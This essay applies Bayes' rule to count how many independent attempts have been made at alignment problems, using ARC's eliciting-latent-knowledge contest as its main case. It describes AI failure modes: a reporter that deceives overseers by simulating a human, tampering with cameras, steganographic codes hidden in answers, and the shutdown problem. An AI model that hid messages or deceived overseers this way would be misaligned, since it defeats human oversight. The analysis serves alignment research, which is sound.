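# Counting effectively independent attempts at an alignment problem

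## What a record of failed attempts can show

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems that outperform the people who oversee them. Researchers have worked on it since the early 2000s, and its central problems remain open, perhaps because they have no solution, or none that anyone will find, or because too few people have tried. A long list of failures can overstate how much has been tried, since twenty failed projects may be slight variations on one idea. Counting effectively independent attempts means working out how many separate tries such a list contains. For example, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, received 197 proposals in a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (training a model to report honestly what it knows, even when people cannot check), but the total alone does not show how many separate tries those proposals contained.

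Here, an attempt is one proposal, project or research programme that could have solved the stated problem. A problem is solvable if people or AI systems working on it could find a solution that meets the stated standard.

### Why a failure is evidence at all

Every attempt on an unsolvable problem fails. An attempt on a hard but solvable problem will probably fail too, but it might succeed. A failed attempt is therefore slight evidence that the problem is unsolvable. The better the attempt was, the stronger this evidence is. If a locksmith works on a lock for an hour without opening it, there is decent reason to think the lock has jammed, but a child's failure with a hairpin is almost no evidence of that.

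Suppose 1,000 research fields each have one open problem, and half of the problems are solvable. Each field makes twenty attempts, and each attempt on a solvable problem has a 5% chance of success. All twenty attempts fail in the 500 fields with unsolvable problems. They also all fail in about 179 of the 500 fields with solvable problems, because the chance of twenty failures there is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. An observer who knows only that a field has failed twenty times should therefore be about 26% confident (179 out of 679) that its problem is solvable, roughly half the initial 50%.

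The general version is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write s for the prior, meaning the confidence that the problem is solvable before anyone looks at the record. Write p for each attempt's chance of success if the problem is solvable, and n for the number of failures. Then the confidence that remains, the posterior, is:

posterior = s(1 − p)^n / (s(1 − p)^n + 1 − s)

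The numerator is the probability that the problem is solvable and all n attempts failed. The denominator adds the probability that the problem is unsolvable, in which case every attempt was certain to fail. Each failure multiplies the odds of solvability by (1 − p). With p = 0.05, the first failure lowers confidence that the problem is solvable from 0.50 to 0.49, and it takes many more failures to lower it substantially.

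The table gives the posterior for a starting confidence of 0.5. All the figures are illustrative.

| Failures | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

A hundred failed attempts with a 1% chance of success each reduce confidence that a problem is solvable by almost the same amount as twenty failed attempts with a 5% chance each. When n attempts each have a small chance p of success, the reduction depends roughly on np, the expected number of successes if the problem is solvable. Knowing that a field has failed a hundred times is therefore not very informative without some estimate of p, which nobody observes directly. If p is very low, a solvable problem will look like an unsolvable one for a long time.

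### Twenty ideas, or one idea twenty times

Two imaginary fields each have twenty failed attempts. In the first, twenty teams pursued twenty unrelated ideas, so the calculation above applies unchanged and gives a posterior of 0.26.

In the second field, all twenty teams worked on a single idea. One team used a bigger model, another used different data, and a third changed the training schedule. Suppose for simplicity that either every version of the idea works or none does. Each team on its own still had a 5% chance of success on a solvable problem, so n is 20 and p is 0.05, as before, and the formula again gives 0.26.

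That answer is wrong. Once the first team had failed, the other nineteen were bound to fail whether or not the problem was solvable, so their failures are not evidence either way. The second field has effectively made one attempt, and the correct posterior is 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49.

The mistake is multiplying 0.95 by itself twenty times. The chance that all twenty attempts fail is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, times the chance that the third fails given that the first two did, and so on. In the first field every factor is 0.95, but in the second field the first factor is 0.95 and the rest are 1.

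The formula requires conditional independence, meaning that if the problem is solvable, learning that one attempt failed does not change the chance that another fails. Without the assumption that the problem is solvable, failures are always slightly correlated, because each one makes it more plausible that the problem has no solution and that the next attempt will also fail. (In the first field, one failure raises the chance of a second from 0.975 to 0.976.) The formula already accounts for this correlation, but not for any that remains once we assume the problem is solvable.

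Correlation, usually written ρ, measures how strong that remaining link is. It runs from 0, where the outcomes of two attempts are unrelated, as in the first field, to 1, where they are identical, as in the second. Real fields fall somewhere between, and statisticians have models for such cases.

The opposite error is also possible but less common. Suppose a locked box comes with twenty keys, and no other key could fit the lock. Each key again has a 5% chance, but after twenty failures the posterior is 0 because there are no keys left to try. Each failure makes the remaining keys more likely to work, so the attempts are negatively correlated. Research is seldom like this, because nobody has a complete list of the ideas that might work.

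Overcounting independent attempts makes people too pessimistic about a problem when the attempts have failed, and too optimistic when the attempts are future bets. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the alignment theory startup Timaeus formed a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026. Sequent described its plan as a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail", any one of which would raise confidence in the outcome if it succeeded. Sequent has since been renamed Resolution, and *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes its new funding. Suppose, for illustration, that such a portfolio held ten bets with a 5% chance each. If the bets were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. If all ten depended on the same premise and succeeded or failed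 together, it would be 5%.

### Why attempts fail together

Correlation between attempts usually comes from shared assumptions, from shared people and institutions, or from shared formalisms.

A shared assumption is a premise that several attempts need, so that all of them fail if it is false. A commenter on the strategy update that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), an AI alignment nonprofit, published in January compared the field with physics in the late 1800s. Physicists were so committed to the idea of absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Even Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of the main ideas of special relativity, never reached the full theory. Each failure to detect the ether was evidence against the ether, but only very weak evidence against the existence of a good theory of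 light and motion, which Albert Einstein published in 1905. Someone who treated finding the ether and explaining how light moves as the same problem would have badly misread the record.

A researcher who writes five proposals brings the same training and blind spots to all five, and organisations have a similar effect on a larger scale. MIRI ran workshops on the mathematical foundations of alignment between 2013 and 2018, and its MIRIx program paid for groups around the world to hold their own. Counting by group would treat these as many separate efforts, even though one organisation funded them all. A prominent failure can also narrow what others are willing to try. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, an older forum post, blames part of the field's slow progress on researchers who keep strange ideas to themselves because they imagine that MIRI has already tried and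 failed. This is a guess about motives, with no survey to support it. If it is right, the record is missing the attempts that would have differed most from the existing ones.

A formalism is the mathematical or conceptual language in which researchers state a problem, and it limits the answers they can reach. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* applies this criticism to weak-to-strong generalization, a line of work at OpenAI in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Its author, who criticised the project inside OpenAI at the time, thinks it was unpromising from the outset because it stayed within the concepts of ordinary machine learning. Supporters of the work would dispute this, but if the criticism is right, follow-up projects in the same terms would have the same weakness. Mathematics has firmer examples. On P versus NP, the question of whether every problem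 whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) lists three lines of attack that mathematicians have already ruled out. Once a theorem rules out a line of attack, more attempts along it add nothing to the evidence.

These sources overlap a good deal. A student who learns a formalism from a supervisor also picks up the supervisor's assumptions, so an analyst who discounts once for each source may count the same link three times.

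### Has alignment had many tries or few?

The arithmetic matters for alignment because people are using it to decide what to do. Those who want to reduce the risk from AI can spend money and effort on aligning it or on slowing it down (Herd and cousin_it, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, 28 November 2026). The less solvable alignment looks, the stronger the case for slowing down.

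Those who think the hard problems have had many tries can point to MIRI. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, though at first it aimed to speed AI up. It worked on mathematical foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its head, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that he and the founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. By January 2024 MIRI thought it very unlikely that the field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. That judgement leaves open whether the problem could be solved with more time, and MIRI's proposal to halt AI development until the alignment problem has a solution suggests that it thinks one is possible.

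*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that work on AI safety and alignment since 2001 amounts to between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, compared with 3,000 to 6,000 over 55 years for P versus NP, a famously hard mathematical problem. These figures are rough, and each range runs from the lowest to the highest estimate that language models gave when asked. If they are about right, alignment has probably had at least as much work as P versus NP in less than half the time.

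The opposing view is that hardly anyone has tried. The commenter who brought up the ether thought that perhaps 10 to 20 people had formed original lines of attack, many of them with similar conceptual backgrounds, and did not find this overwhelming evidence of doom. More recently, *PSA* (Nguyen and Barnett, 12 June 2026) argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, listing the Alignment Research Center, probably Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. Nguyen and Barnett later conceded that their original title was too provocative. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, because better supervision methods and research on understanding today's models will probably matter for later ones. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people work full-time in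 technical AI safety, a broader category, up from about 300 in 2022.

Ten people, a few hundred people and 10,000 person-years can all be correct because they are counts of different things, but none of them is n, the number of effectively independent attempts. If each of McAleese's 600 workers counted as an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, confidence that the problem is solvable would fall to practically zero. That is absurd, since colleagues on one project are not separate attempts. With 15 original lines of attack, the middle of the commenter's range, and the same illustrative 5%, confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.32 if the lines are independent. It falls only to 0.49 if they amount to one idea because the people behind them have similar backgrounds.

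MIRI also complains in its 2024 update that most of the field works on topics other than the core difficulties, or assumes those difficulties away. If so, most of the field's projects could never have solved the problem, and their failures should not count against its solvability. MIRI's pessimism then has to rest on its own attempts and its arguments about why the problem is hard, with little support from the wider field's long record.

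*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* traces the disagreement to two beliefs that help justify putting alignment in the same class as P versus NP. The first is that much current work will not carry over to superintelligence, and the second is that the solution needs some abstract advance that at most a few people are pursuing. Somebody who believes both can accept the whole 10,000 person-years and still say there have been very few tries. The author doubts both, and expects alignment to be more like air safety or nuclear safety, where engineers add precautions until the result is safe enough. Some of the newer research fits that expectation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately produce misbehaviour in real models under test conditions to measure whether a remedy works. A failed test counts against the remedy, but it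 is very little evidence about whether alignment is solvable, because nobody expected that remedy to solve alignment by itself.

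## Deciding what counts as an attempt and as a failure

Before counting attempts, an analyst has to decide what the problem is, what counts as one attempt, and what counts as failure. Making these decisions after looking at the record allows almost any number, since a pessimist can include every proposal ever written down and an optimist can dismiss all but three or four as unserious. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made these decisions easier than usual in its 2022 contest by publishing a detailed statement of the problem and an explicit standard for rejecting solutions.

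### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. The building holds a diamond and has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. An AI system runs the devices because they are too complicated for people to operate.

The core of the system is the predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video can look good even when the diamond is gone, because some actions might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. A predictor that correctly forecasts the faked video must, in some sense, know about the fake. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the system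 to report that knowledge.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in cases they cannot check. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two very different reporters would both get perfect marks on the easy cases:

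- The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If the video shows a diamond, it answers yes.

These reporters disagree only when people cannot tell what happened, and the training data contain no such cases. If people mislabel some of the easy cases, the data favour the human simulator, which copies those mistakes.

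### One counterexample is enough

ARC tests ideas through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible situation in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can reply that the situation is implausible or contradicts itself. If that reply fails, the strategy fails, even if the situation is unlikely.

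For example, the builder might have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage, since the operator knows what happened. The breaker answers with a reporter that draws the best conclusions any human could draw from the video. It would pass training because it would catch every trick a human operator could invent, but it would miss tricks that rely on physics no human knows. The builder might also run experiments to check whether the sensors still work. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* objects that tampering might also affect the sensors that record the experiment, or the equipment that carries it out.

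The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases do not count against a strategy, but an unambiguous failure counts even if it is unlikely. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of the contest, that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice".

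Christiano and colleagues gave two main reasons for being so strict. They feared that a method might work on human-level AI but fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because researchers can reject ideas using simplified examples instead of waiting for experiments.

A solution must also add only a little to the computation needed to train the system without it. One strategy in ARC's report uses AI assistants to teach people enough science to label harder cases. The objection is that training the assistants might take much more computation than training the SmartVault's own AI. This objection would disappear without the limit on computation. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked whether ARC considered the unlimited version solved, adding that there might be other counterexamples that were harder to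 formulate. An analyst has to decide whether needing too much computation counts as a failure, because the choice changes the record.

Other researchers use the name ELK for somewhat different problems. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about finding out in practice what existing models believe. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem that someone tallying attempts carelessly might record as settling the problem. The theorem assumes that training rewards answers an evaluator judges correct, that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and that the training strategy has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator rather than one that is honest.

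The theorem does not cover strategies that look inside the model and favour honest ones. ARC had told entrants that better data would probably not be enough, and that they would probably have to "open up the black box". Friedl and colleagues also assumed that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, but in all of ARC's counterexamples the two descriptions differ. The result therefore confirms ARC's suspicion about one class of strategies, in a setting that is easier in this respect, and leaves the rest of the problem open.

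### What the contest counted

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest drew 197 proposals in total. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

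None of the 197 entries solved the problem, but an entrant could win a prize without solving it. The entrant only had to find a strategy that got past every counterexample ARC had described so far, forcing ARC to come up with a new one. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break, but no prize exceeded $20,000.

Winning a prize also became harder during the contest. When several entries shared an idea, ARC could publish a counterexample that later entries had to address, so a strategy that won a prize in January might not have won one in February. ARC also admitted that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. Prizes are therefore a poor measure of failure. Whether an entry solved worst-case ELK,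 which none of the 197 did, is a better test because the answer does not depend on when the entry arrived.

Some of the 197 were probably not attempts, if an attempt has to be something that could have solved the stated problem. The rules let people submit a broad idea together with their own counterexample to it, so those entrants already knew that the idea failed. Other entrants may have misunderstood what they were supposed to solve. One of them complained in *Can you be Not Even Wrong in AI Alignment?* that ARC seemed to forbid assumptions about a model's architecture but then made such assumptions in its own examples.

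### Proposals, people, years or compute

Even in the first round, the count is 30 by proposal and 25 by person. A count of people can also include the same person twice. ARC reported eight first-round winners, but its list has only seven different names because Jacob Hilton appears once alone and once with a co-author.

A proposal can also depend partly on someone who did not write it. When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it gave retroactive prizes to four people for earlier ideas. One of them commented under ARC's announcement of the first-round winners that they would have been about half as likely to have the idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The winner suggested giving Viteri 25% of the money, based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Half of the prize depended on both people, and splitting that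 half equally gives Viteri a quarter of the total.

The table shows how the count, and an initial confidence of 0.50 that worst-case ELK is solvable, change when the unit changes but the chance of success per unit stays at 1%. The counts of people and person-years and all the confidence figures are illustrative. They assume the first round's ratio of people to proposals, 25 hours of work per proposal, a working year of 2,000 hours, and independent attempts.

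| Unit | Count for the contest | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 197 | 0.12 |
| Person | about 164 | 0.16 |
| Person-year of work | about 2.5 | 0.49 |
| Organisation running the contest | 1 | 0.50 |
| Model trained for the contest | 0 (the rules required none) | 0.50 |

The same contest should not leave confidence at anything from 0.12 to 0.50 depending on the unit counted. The mistake is keeping the 1% chance of success fixed when the unit changes. On these assumptions a person-year contains about 80 proposals, so a 1% chance per proposal implies a 55% chance per person-year. Hardly anyone would expect a typical entrant to have a better than even chance of solving ELK in a year, so 1% per proposal was much too high. If a 2% chance per person-year seems more reasonable, each proposal had a chance of roughly 0.025%, and the failure of all 197 lowers confidence only from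 0.50 to 0.49.

Counting person-years also lets us compare the contest with ARC's own work. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, commented under the Alignment Research Center results that ARC had spent about nine months on the problem. If two people worked on it full-time (another illustrative figure), that is 1.5 person-years, not far short of the 2.5 for the contest. Counting proposals instead would give 197 attempts for the entrants and perhaps a handful for ARC.

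Person-years give an hour from a newcomer the same weight as an hour from someone who has studied the problem for months. Proposals are easy to count, but one can easily be split into several. Counting organisations can treat several unrelated projects as one attempt. Compute suits research in which progress comes from running experiments, but it is useless for a contest that people could enter with a written document. For a record like ARC's, it makes sense to list proposals, since that is how the entries arrived, and then to check the assumed chance of success per proposal against the hours of work behind it.

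### How the definition of a trial can drive the result

Davidson (2021) had the same difficulty with a larger question in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He estimated the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036, mostly from their having tried since 1956 without success. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost.

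He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance that the next trial succeeds, after n failures and no successes, at 1/(n + 2). If each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success was 1/66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. But the rule also gives a 91% chance of success in the first ten years, because it puts the chance that n trials all fail at 1/(n + 1). The figure is 83% if those ten years are divided into five two-year trials, and 99% if they are divided into 120 one-month trials.

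The definitions disagree because Laplace's rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whether it lasts a month or two years. Davidson instead started from a judgement about a fixed period, such as a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, and worked out the chance per trial from that. A shorter trial then gets a smaller chance, and the choice between months and years hardly matters. The ELK table needed the same correction.

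Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 still depended on how he defined a trial. It was 4% when he counted calendar years, 8% when each trial was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and 15% when each was a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. Researcher numbers and compute were growing quickly, so those definitions produced more trials by 2036. Part of the rise to 15% came from giving half the weight to a later starting date. Switching from years to researchers or compute changes the assumption about what drives progress, while dividing years into months only changes the units.

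The same choice arises for alignment. Counting calendar years gives 2005 as much weight as 2025, while counting researcher-years gives 2025 far more, because McAleese estimates that the field doubled in size between 2022 and 2025 alone.

A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that it makes no sense to treat a "first trial" as a clear-cut thing. Davidson replies that the trials need not be literally real, because his results depend on the inputs he chose and hardly at all on the trial model, which is a way of spreading probability over the total effort required. The objection matters less for ELK proposals, which at least arrived as separate documents, than for a research programme that changes direction over a decade.

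### Refuted, abandoned, partly successful, never tested

An attempt can end without success in several ways. Somebody may refute it by showing that it does not work. People may also abandon it because the money or interest ran out, solve only part of the problem, or never test the idea. Only a refutation is full evidence against the idea, because the other outcomes could happen even if the idea was sound.

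The formula for independent attempts can account for how well each attempt was tested. If d is the chance that the work people did would have revealed a success, given that the idea was sound, then a failure multiplies the odds of solvability by (1 − pd) instead of (1 − p). The value of d is 1 for a refuted attempt, 0 for an untested one, and somewhere in between for an abandoned one.

Suppose there are twenty independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. If somebody refuted all of them, confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.26, as before. If instead five were refuted, eight were abandoned when d was 0.2, and seven were never tested, confidence falls only to 0.42. These figures are illustrative, but it seems plausible that only a quarter of twenty research projects would reach a clear negative result.

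Partial success needs separate treatment because it can raise confidence that the full problem is solvable. If a partial result is twice as likely when the full problem is solvable as when it is not, it doubles the odds of solvability, raising a probability of 0.50 to 0.67. If people could have solved the easier part whether or not the full problem is solvable, their success is not evidence about the rest.

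Many real cases are hard to classify. MIRI's leaders gave up on making their 2017 research programme the main effort because they had lost hope in it, which is stronger evidence of failure than running out of money but weaker than a refutation. One ELK entrant argued under the Alignment Research Center (ARC) results that ARC had no valid counterexample to their proposal, which was to train a model to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, and then to choose the answer that made the actual state most likely. Well into the exchange, the person replying for ARC realised that they had been looking at a different submission by the same entrant. They agreed that the idea looked more promising than similar ones ARC had already broken, and sketched a new counterexample that they thought would work, though they admitted it was not yet a formal description. A tally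 should not give that entry the same weight as a proposal that fell to a simple and undisputed objection.

ARC also had doubts about at least one of its other counterexamples. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person would believe. ARC replied that the best compression might involve simulating a person, but that it was unclear whether this was computationally feasible.

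### What a strict standard rules out

A commenter on the Alignment Research Center results thought that insisting on the worst case was a mistake because it "locks out the most promising directions for solving it". The commenter argued that training data never fully determine what a model learns, so any solution has to rely on some structural fact about the model. A solution that must work for every conceivable model cannot rely on any such fact.

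One example is a suggestion, in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, to force AI systems to use human concepts by rewarding them for describing the world in terms that people understand. Another commenter answered that this might work in practice if it did not make the AI much less capable and if developers agreed not to build the riskier kind. But ARC was not looking for a solution of that form, since a developer who ignored the restriction might end up with a better predictor. The proposal is therefore refuted under ARC's standard but untested under a practical one, because nobody trained a model to find out how much less capable the restriction would make it.

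This affects what the 197 failures are evidence about. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal had a 5% chance of working on the models people actually build, and that ARC rejects it because it fails in a situation that has a 10% chance of describing those models. If the proposal was no more likely to work in that situation than elsewhere, it still has at least a 4.5% chance of working in practice, so counting it as a failed practical attempt would be wrong.

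Proposals also fail faster under a strict standard. ARC could reject a written proposal with a written counterexample, which let it get through 197 proposals within months. A practical test usually requires training a model, so a field that uses the practical standard will have a shorter list of failures even if its ideas are no better.

But a lenient standard can record a success that does not last. Christiano and colleagues worried that methods that depend on AI systems being unable to outsmart people might work in every test until the systems became much more capable. I think we have to keep a separate tally for each standard. The contest then counts as evidence against the existence of a worst-case solution, with whatever weight its entries deserve, but hardly at all against solutions that would work on real models.

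### What the record leaves out

ARC said it would not post all the submissions, though it encouraged entrants to post their own. Its published summary sorts about 90% of them into families by the counterexample that defeats them, which leaves roughly 20 proposals undescribed. Some of those may have been too muddled to sort, and others may have been the most unusual ideas in the contest, which matter most for counting independent attempts.

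Another 141 entries won neither a prize nor an honourable mention, and outsiders can learn what they proposed only if somebody wrote about them. For example, one entrant who had won nothing described a proposal in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* to train a deliberate human simulator alongside the reporter, and then penalise the reporter for using a similar amount of computation. Research outside contests leaves even fewer records, because nobody has to submit anything. When failures are missing from the count, a problem looks less thoroughly tried than it is, and the analyst ends up too optimistic.

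A tally can also miss successes when people redefine the problem. Somebody solves one part, that part gets its own name, and the old name then covers only what is still unsolved. Fixing the criteria in advance guards against this, as in the prediction-market question *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*. It would resolve to "no" if somebody solved worst-case ELK in a way that was fairly easy to use, if it became clear that ELK was easy in practice or unnecessary, or if researchers found a substantially simpler subproblem that was the real crux for alignment and moved their efforts to it. In that last case ELK would stop being a major problem although nobody had solved it, and a tally that tracked only ELK would show only failures.

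The Alignment Research Center (ARC) might itself have changed the problem, though Xu wrote under its results that ARC was unlikely to relax it without a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason the original was impossible. If ARC did relax it, the analyst should start a new tally on that date and recheck the old proposals, since some that failed the original standard might pass the new one.

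## Grouping attempts by shared assumptions and formalisms

After listing the attempts, an analyst needs to work out which of them would have failed together. The objection that defeated each attempt is a better guide than its title or method, because attempts defeated by the same objection usually relied on the same assumption. Proposals that look quite different can depend on the same premise, and proposals that use the same technique can fail for unrelated reasons.

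### From objections to families

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the premises that each attempt needs in order to succeed.
2. Record the objection that defeated it, along with anything the objection itself takes for granted.
3. Build a table with a row for each attempt and a column for each objection, and mark every objection that applies, including those nobody raised at the time.
4. Ask of each objection whether it would survive any change of detail in the attempt.
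5. Put attempts that fall to the same surviving objection into one family.

Marking every objection is useful because critics usually stop after finding a good one, so two attempts with different recorded objections may each be vulnerable to both.

The question about changes of detail separates objections to an idea from objections to one version of it. Suppose inventors built twenty perpetual motion machines, and each stopped for its own reason, such as rough bearings or a warped wheel. Better parts would answer these objections, but the conservation of energy would still stop every machine, so the twenty machines are one family.

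Christiano and colleagues describe a similar habit in their work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They usually start with a broad idea that many training strategies could share, and the breaker first looks for a counterexample to the whole category. If that proves difficult, the builder adds details. A counterexample that works before the builder adds details is a good basis for grouping attempts into a family.

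### Four families of ELK proposals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sorted about 90% of its contest entries by the counterexample that defeats them. It described nine main strategies and seven more under "Other proposals". Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had also considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

All of them try to train a reporter that translates what the predictor knows (the direct translator) rather than one that works out what a person watching the video would believe (the human simulator). ARC lists more prize-winning entries under one strategy, making the reporter useful to another AI, than under all the others together. These entrants proposed training a second AI on some task, most often guessing the predictor's activations (the numbers its network computes on the way to a prediction), and rewarding the reporter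 when its answers helped. They hoped that honest answers would be the simplest way to pass on useful information.

ARC's first counterexample to this was steganography, hiding a message inside an innocent one. A reporter could hide a code in its wording, or in arbitrary answers to questions people cannot settle, and the second AI could learn to read it. Entrants responded by limiting the reporter to a small set of possible answers and checking that its answers were consistent with one another. ARC then described a reporter that hides information in its answers about facts the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions would remove that example. But the video also leaves open whether somebody has tampered with the camera, so the reporter has a reason to use that answer, the one people most need to be true, as part of its code.

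Another strategy was to require the reporter to be continuous, meaning that its answers should not change much when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber hides the theft of a diamond by sliding a screen in front of the camera and playing a film of the diamond on it. The robber tries this many times, and the screen goes up faster each time. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so a person watching the video doesn't see it move. The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches to saying that the diamond is safe. A penalty for sudden switches should therefore favour the direct translator.

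Using continuity to favour the direct translator only works if the predictor represents similar worlds in similar ways. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes its activations only slightly but greatly changes the world they describe, so honest answers would change abruptly too. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation does not obviously help, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity that reliably favoured the direct translator.

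Several entrants wanted to penalise reporters for depending on too many activations. The human simulator needs to know what the video shows, whereas the direct translator can look at the intermediate results from which the predictor worked out the video. ARC answered each version of the idea separately:

- If the reporter chooses which activations to read, it may sometimes need fewer of them to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
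- If it always has to read the same few activations, it may be unable to answer honestly, because the predictor might store a given fact in a different place each time.
- If it sees a random selection, then any selection large enough for honest translation may also be large enough for simulating a person.

A related idea is to have a separate model compress the predictor's state so that the reporter could still answer a large set of questions but nobody could reconstruct the video from the compressed version. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates a person, works out which possible worlds that person would consider likely, and stores only enough to pick out one of them. This takes less space than an honest summary because it discards everything that means nothing to a person, but it also reproduces the person's mistakes. In practice, ARC expected a mixture of honest translation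 in some places and imitation of people in others.

### The premise behind many of the counterexamples

Much of ARC's list depends on the assumption that simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating honestly. ARC's objections to five of the sixteen strategies explicitly start from this assumption. For example, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. ARC replied that a reporter could use that state as a source of randomness to pick one of the worlds that fit the video. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than honest translation, then simulating a person and making a random choice is too. The same reasoning applies to a human simulator scrambled beyond recognition, and to one that guesses at parts of the video that the experimenters have hidden.

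The table shows one way to sort ARC's nine main strategies by three recurring objections. In the first objection column, "computation" means that the human simulator is simpler or faster than the direct translator, and "information" means that the simulator needs less information about the predictor's state.

| Strategy | Simulating a person takes less | The reporter can exploit a code or a fiction | The predictor's state has no convenient layout |
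|---|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | computation | yes | – |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict people | computation | – | – |
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | – | yes | – |
| Require continuity | – | – | yes |
| Depend on fewer activations | information | – | yes |
| Compress the predictor's state | information | – | – |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check the results | – | yes | yes |
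| Train a series of reporters for stronger and stronger predictors | computation | – | yes |
| Let the predictor consult a model of human reasoning | – | yes | – |

In the last row, the predictor would hand part of its work to an AI that reasons as people do. The hope is that this AI could help only if the reporter described the situation truthfully. The reporter could instead describe a fictional computer in the corner of the room that is running whatever calculation the predictor needs.

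No single objection applies to all nine strategies, so they contain more than one idea. Some strategies face two objections, and an analyst who wants to put each strategy in one family has to decide which objection matters more. It helps to ask whether changing a detail of the strategy removes the objection. For example, the lack of a convenient layout is a problem for reporters that always read the same activations, but letting the reporter choose its activations removes that problem. The reporter then needs less information to simulate a person than to be honest. The same objection defeats compression, so these two strategies belong in the same family.

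The premise about complexity comes from ARC's original report, where Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters. This ought to favour honesty, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while a direct translator only needs a rule for each human concept. But the predictor can keep growing while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor reasons about individual atoms, the rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than the entire model of a person.

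A penalty on computing time faces a similar problem, but the argument against it is less conclusive. The direct translator may be able to reuse work that the predictor has done, while the human simulator has to do its own inference from the video. If the training examples included hard enough inferences, simulating a person might be slower. Christiano and colleagues could not rule this out. They thought the penalty offered much more hope than the strategies they had rejected, and left it for further research.

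If somebody found such a set of examples, the starting premise of several of ARC's counterexamples would be false at once. The strategies they defeat might still fail, but showing that would take a new counterexample for each. Those strategies all assume that some test favors honesty, so their failures are not conditionally independent.

### Agents with one utility function

A shared formalism can link attempts, just as a shared assumption can. One example is the shutdown problem, in which researchers want an agent that shuts down when people press a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls a model with a single utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a score) "the typical assumption in AI shutdown problems".

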